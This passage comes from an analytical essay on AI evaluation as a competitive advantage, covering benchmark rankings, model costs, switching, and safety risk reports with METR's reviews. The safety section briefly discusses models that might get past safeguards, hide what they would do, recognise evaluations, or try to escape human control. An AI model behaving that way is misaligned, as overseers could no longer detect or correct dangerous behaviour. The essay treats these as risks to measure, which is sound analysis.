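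Prolific supplies people for AI training and evaluation, so it benefits if companies believe this result. Its article describes how it screened the respondents but not how it recruited them. The question compared evaluation design only with other work people do for AI, such as labelling data, so a practitioner could have chosen it while believing that a stronger model or more computing power mattered much more.

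Another question, which did include computing as an option, asked for the biggest bottleneck in work on AI safety and alignment. Of those who answered, 30% chose the limits of human feedback, 24% evaluation, 22% gaps in theory and 15% computing and other resources. This supports the view that people doing that work have difficulty with measurement. The first two answers differ by about seven people, too few to show which is more common.

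Even a perfect survey of this kind would measure only opinion. People tend to name whatever is slowing them down, but a bottleneck that slows every company equally gives none of them an advantage. People also don't reliably know what helps them. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

Success can also lead to better measurement. Pan and colleagues found that teams in several fields built tests in the same way. They started with a small set of questions and answers, collected data on what users did, and added cases that experts had reviewed. A team with a popular product has more users to learn from, so the product's success improves its tests. If analysts later found that successful companies had better tests, this could explain some or all of the correlation.

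A fairer comparison would follow companies that adopted evaluation tools at different times, as Chen and Stratton did for AI coding tools. A company with many product teams could go further by randomly choosing which get a dedicated evaluation engineer this year and which get one next year, then comparing how often the agents' work had to be corrected in each group. The count of corrections has to come from customers or independent reviewers, because a team with new tests will find more faults and could look worse as a result.

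### Are the leading models interchangeable?

People who call evaluations the "real moat" assume that models have become commodities, meaning that one does as well as another. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models for buyers, scores them with an Intelligence Index that combines nine evaluations. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in mid-November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon followed with 60 points and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59, while the much cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57. On these figures, a buyer has several similar models to choose from.

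How far open-weight models, whose trained networks anyone can download, appear to trail the leading model depends on the tests. The gap grew in October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced or upgraded several of the evaluations in its index. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed by 12 points, compared with a 3-point gap on the previous version. Its developer had not yet released the weights, though, and the best models already available to download trailed by 26. Some of the increase from 3 points to 12 arose because the new index spreads scores more widely. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at low and maximum effort doubled, and the same gap for Claude Sonnet 5.5 grew from 20 points to 29. If a 3-point gap grew in the same proportions, it would become 4 to 6 points. The remaining difference suggests that the new evaluations include work at which open-weight models are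 worse. The older tests may also have inflated the scores of models that had seen similar questions in training. Private or held-out data rose from 40% of the index in early September to 60% after the October revision, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

An overall score also doesn't show how much models differ from one kind of work to another. In October, six different models ranked first on at least one of the nine evaluations. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 12 points overall but scored highest on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0.

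Nor are the models interchangeable in price. The table shows what a task in the October index cost.

| Model and effort setting | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |

At the highest scores, a buyer pays about eight times as much for three more points. On a budget of about a dollar per task, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by about 20 points. The two models are close substitutes only for a buyer who ignores cost.

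Models become better substitutes for one another over time. GPT-6 Astra was one of the two strongest models in early September. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that by the end of that month, a model costing less than a quarter as much came within a point of it. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched it for about 15% of the cost. The premise that models are commodities therefore holds fairly well for work that the best model of a few months ago could do, but poorly for work that only the newest models can do. A company trying to automate something no agent has yet managed still depends on who has the best model.

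### What it takes to switch

Models were not easily interchangeable for the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed. The teams chose models by trying the strongest ones available on their own work, and 17 of the 20 used proprietary models. Switching when rankings or prices changed was harder, because they had fitted their prompts, harnesses and tests to one model's behaviour, and a newer model could break a working agent. One team kept older models running alongside the new ones for this reason.

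An upgrade can make an agent worse at its job even when the model's overall score rises. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the Intelligence Index but three points lower on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. It lost ground mainly because its score fell 14 points on a test of answering questions about code, where it left out key facts more often. A company whose agent answers such questions would have been wrong to upgrade because of the higher Intelligence Index score. Testing the new version on a few dozen of the company's past questions might have been enough to reveal the problem.

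Rankings can also change faster than companies can respond. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Five days later, its *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) ranked them equal, with Astra costing about 40% as much per task. Records of which models companies paid for before and after such a change would show whether buyers follow rankings, but they would need careful interpretation, because a customer who doesn't switch may have tested the alternative and rejected it, or may have no tests and be afraid to switch.

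Good tests can also let a company use two models together. Suppose a cheap model solves 65% of a company's coding tasks at $1 each, and an expensive one solves 85% at $10 each, including everything the cheap one can do. If a reliable automatic check costs almost nothing, the company can try the cheap model first and pass its failures to the expensive one. The average cost is

1 + 0.35 × 10 = $4.50,

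less than half the price of using the expensive model throughout, with the same 85% success rate. If the check wrongly accepts 10% of the cheap model's failures, the success rate drops to 83%.

The saving can disappear when people do the checking. Let c be the cost of one check, and suppose the company checks everything either model produces. Trying the cheap model first then costs 4.5 + 1.35c on average, against 10 + c for the expensive model alone, so it saves money only if c is below about $16. An engineer's review of a code change can easily cost more than that. A cheap model is therefore worth more to a company that also has a cheap, reliable check, and that company can gain from price cuts that its rivals can't use.

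How much the cost of running a model matters depends on what else the company pays for. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed reported that this cost was very small compared with that of the experts whose work the model supported, such as doctors and senior engineers. In Prolific's survey, only about one in six respondents named cost as a major challenge, making it the least-cited challenge. For companies like these, halving the model bill would do little to distinguish one product from another. It would matter more to a company handling millions of simple requests, and one of the interviewed teams had trained an open-weight model for this reason.

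### What spending can show

A company's spending is some evidence of what it values. When an AI developer buys an evaluation company, the buyer's managers presumably expect the tests and the people who write them to be worth the price. But they may also want the company's customers, data or engineers for other work, and they could be mistaken. The only way to tell whether the purchase helped would be to compare the developer's later results with those of developers that made no such purchase.

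Bhatia writes that spending on computing has grown by orders of magnitude in three years, while spending on the people and processes that turn expert judgement into a useful signal has grown far more slowly. Bhatia sees this as a neglected bottleneck, but someone who expects capability to matter most could equally see it as a sound judgement by companies about where an extra dollar does most good. Bhatia gives no figures for either kind of spending, and Prolific sells services of the kind that Bhatia thinks get too little money.

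Private benchmarks are a more specific investment. The October index gives 15% of its weight to FrontierCode 2.0, a set of 132 coding tasks that the coding-agent company Cognition keeps secret. The benchmark grades each change on whether a project's maintainer would merge it, which addresses the gap METR found between passing tests and passing review. The best model scored 46% and three others scored 42%, a difference of about five tasks. Rivals cannot copy the private tasks, as a moat requires, but Artificial Analysis publishes the scores, so rivals can also use them to choose a model. Cognition's remaining advantage is that it can study its own agent's failures task by task.

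### Decisions about safety

Developers also use evaluations to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses several such risks, including misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and automated research, where models speed up AI development faster than people can manage. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, Anthropic raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept the automated research risk at "low" but with less confidence, because its best task-based evaluations had saturated. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers that automatically filter dangerous requests.

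METR has reviewed both parts of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it removed nothing.

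METR had much wider access for the section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low as of July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the previous report, from February, concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's "very low" rating.

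A conclusion that rests on limited capability lasts only as long as the limit does. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one, that would try to, and that gets past the safeguards. With invented probabilities of 2%, 20% and 30%, the overall risk is

0.02 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.12%.

Now suppose nobody can measure the second number well, and the chance that the model would try could be anywhere from 2% to 50%. The overall risk then lies between 0.01% and 0.3%, so the uncertainty hardly affects the decision. If a later model is 90% likely to be capable enough, the same uncertainty gives a range from 0.5% to 13.5%. Some people might tolerate a 0.5% risk, but almost nobody would tolerate 13.5%. Knowing whether the model would try therefore matters far more for the later model, even though the tests for it are no better. The real numbers are probably not independent, since a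 more capable model may also be better at getting past safeguards and at hiding what it would do.

Anthropic lists as limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise evaluations more often, than it believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training improved a model's behaviour or only taught it to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to talk about auditors verifying safety, because companies do not yet make standardised claims that auditors could check.

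Measurement matters more for safety as models improve, but that alone does not make it a competitive advantage. When a developer avoids a catastrophe, everyone benefits, including its rivals and people who never buy its products. The developer with the stricter test may be the only one to find a danger and delay a release, while a competitor with a weaker test sells its model. Careful safety testing is profitable only if customers, insurers or governments reward it, or if the danger would harm the developer's own business first.

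Competition can make such measurements harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is some sign that a developer's internal findings have commercial value, though the value may come from what they reveal about Anthropic's research rather than from its skill at evaluation. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement about evidence they cannot see, much of which METR describes as open to several interpretations.

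### Legal duties to evaluate

A government can remove the advantage of skipping tests by requiring everyone to run them. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate those models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system, which in practice also means repeated testing. El Filali and Bedar point out that the Act gives little detail on what counts as an adequate evaluation, so providers have to work that out for themselves.

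American agencies have taken a similar approach. NIST's risk management framework calls for documented test sets, metrics and tools, but does not define how much testing is enough. When a company uses an AI model to support a regulatory decision, the Food and Drug Administration asks for evidence that the model is credible for that particular use, which is close to asking for construct validity. NIST's 2026 call for comments on automated benchmarks covers practice in more detail, but it is guidance, and it describes consistent methods as still emerging. A provider that wants to follow the state of the art in Europe therefore has to work towards a standard that specialists have not yet settled.

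Legislators have a good reason to leave the details open. If they had written a coding requirement in 2024, they might sensibly have named SWE-bench Verified, because three professional developers had screened each of its tasks. By February 2026 OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on it because of faulty tests and contamination, but the law would still have required companies to use it. However, when the requirement is vague, two providers can both claim to comply even if one has run a saturated public benchmark once and the other has run private tests many times and read the records. A regulator could reduce this problem without choosing a benchmark by requiring every provider to disclose the versions it used, the share of runs graded, the number of repetitions and the errors found in an audit of passes and failures.

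Requiring all providers to evaluate their agents narrows the differences between providers, at least in the minimum they do. The requirement could still favour companies that already evaluate well, because they would meet it sooner and at lower cost, while a small newcomer might have to pay an outside firm. Firms that sell evaluations would gain customers whether or not the tests improved anyone's agents.
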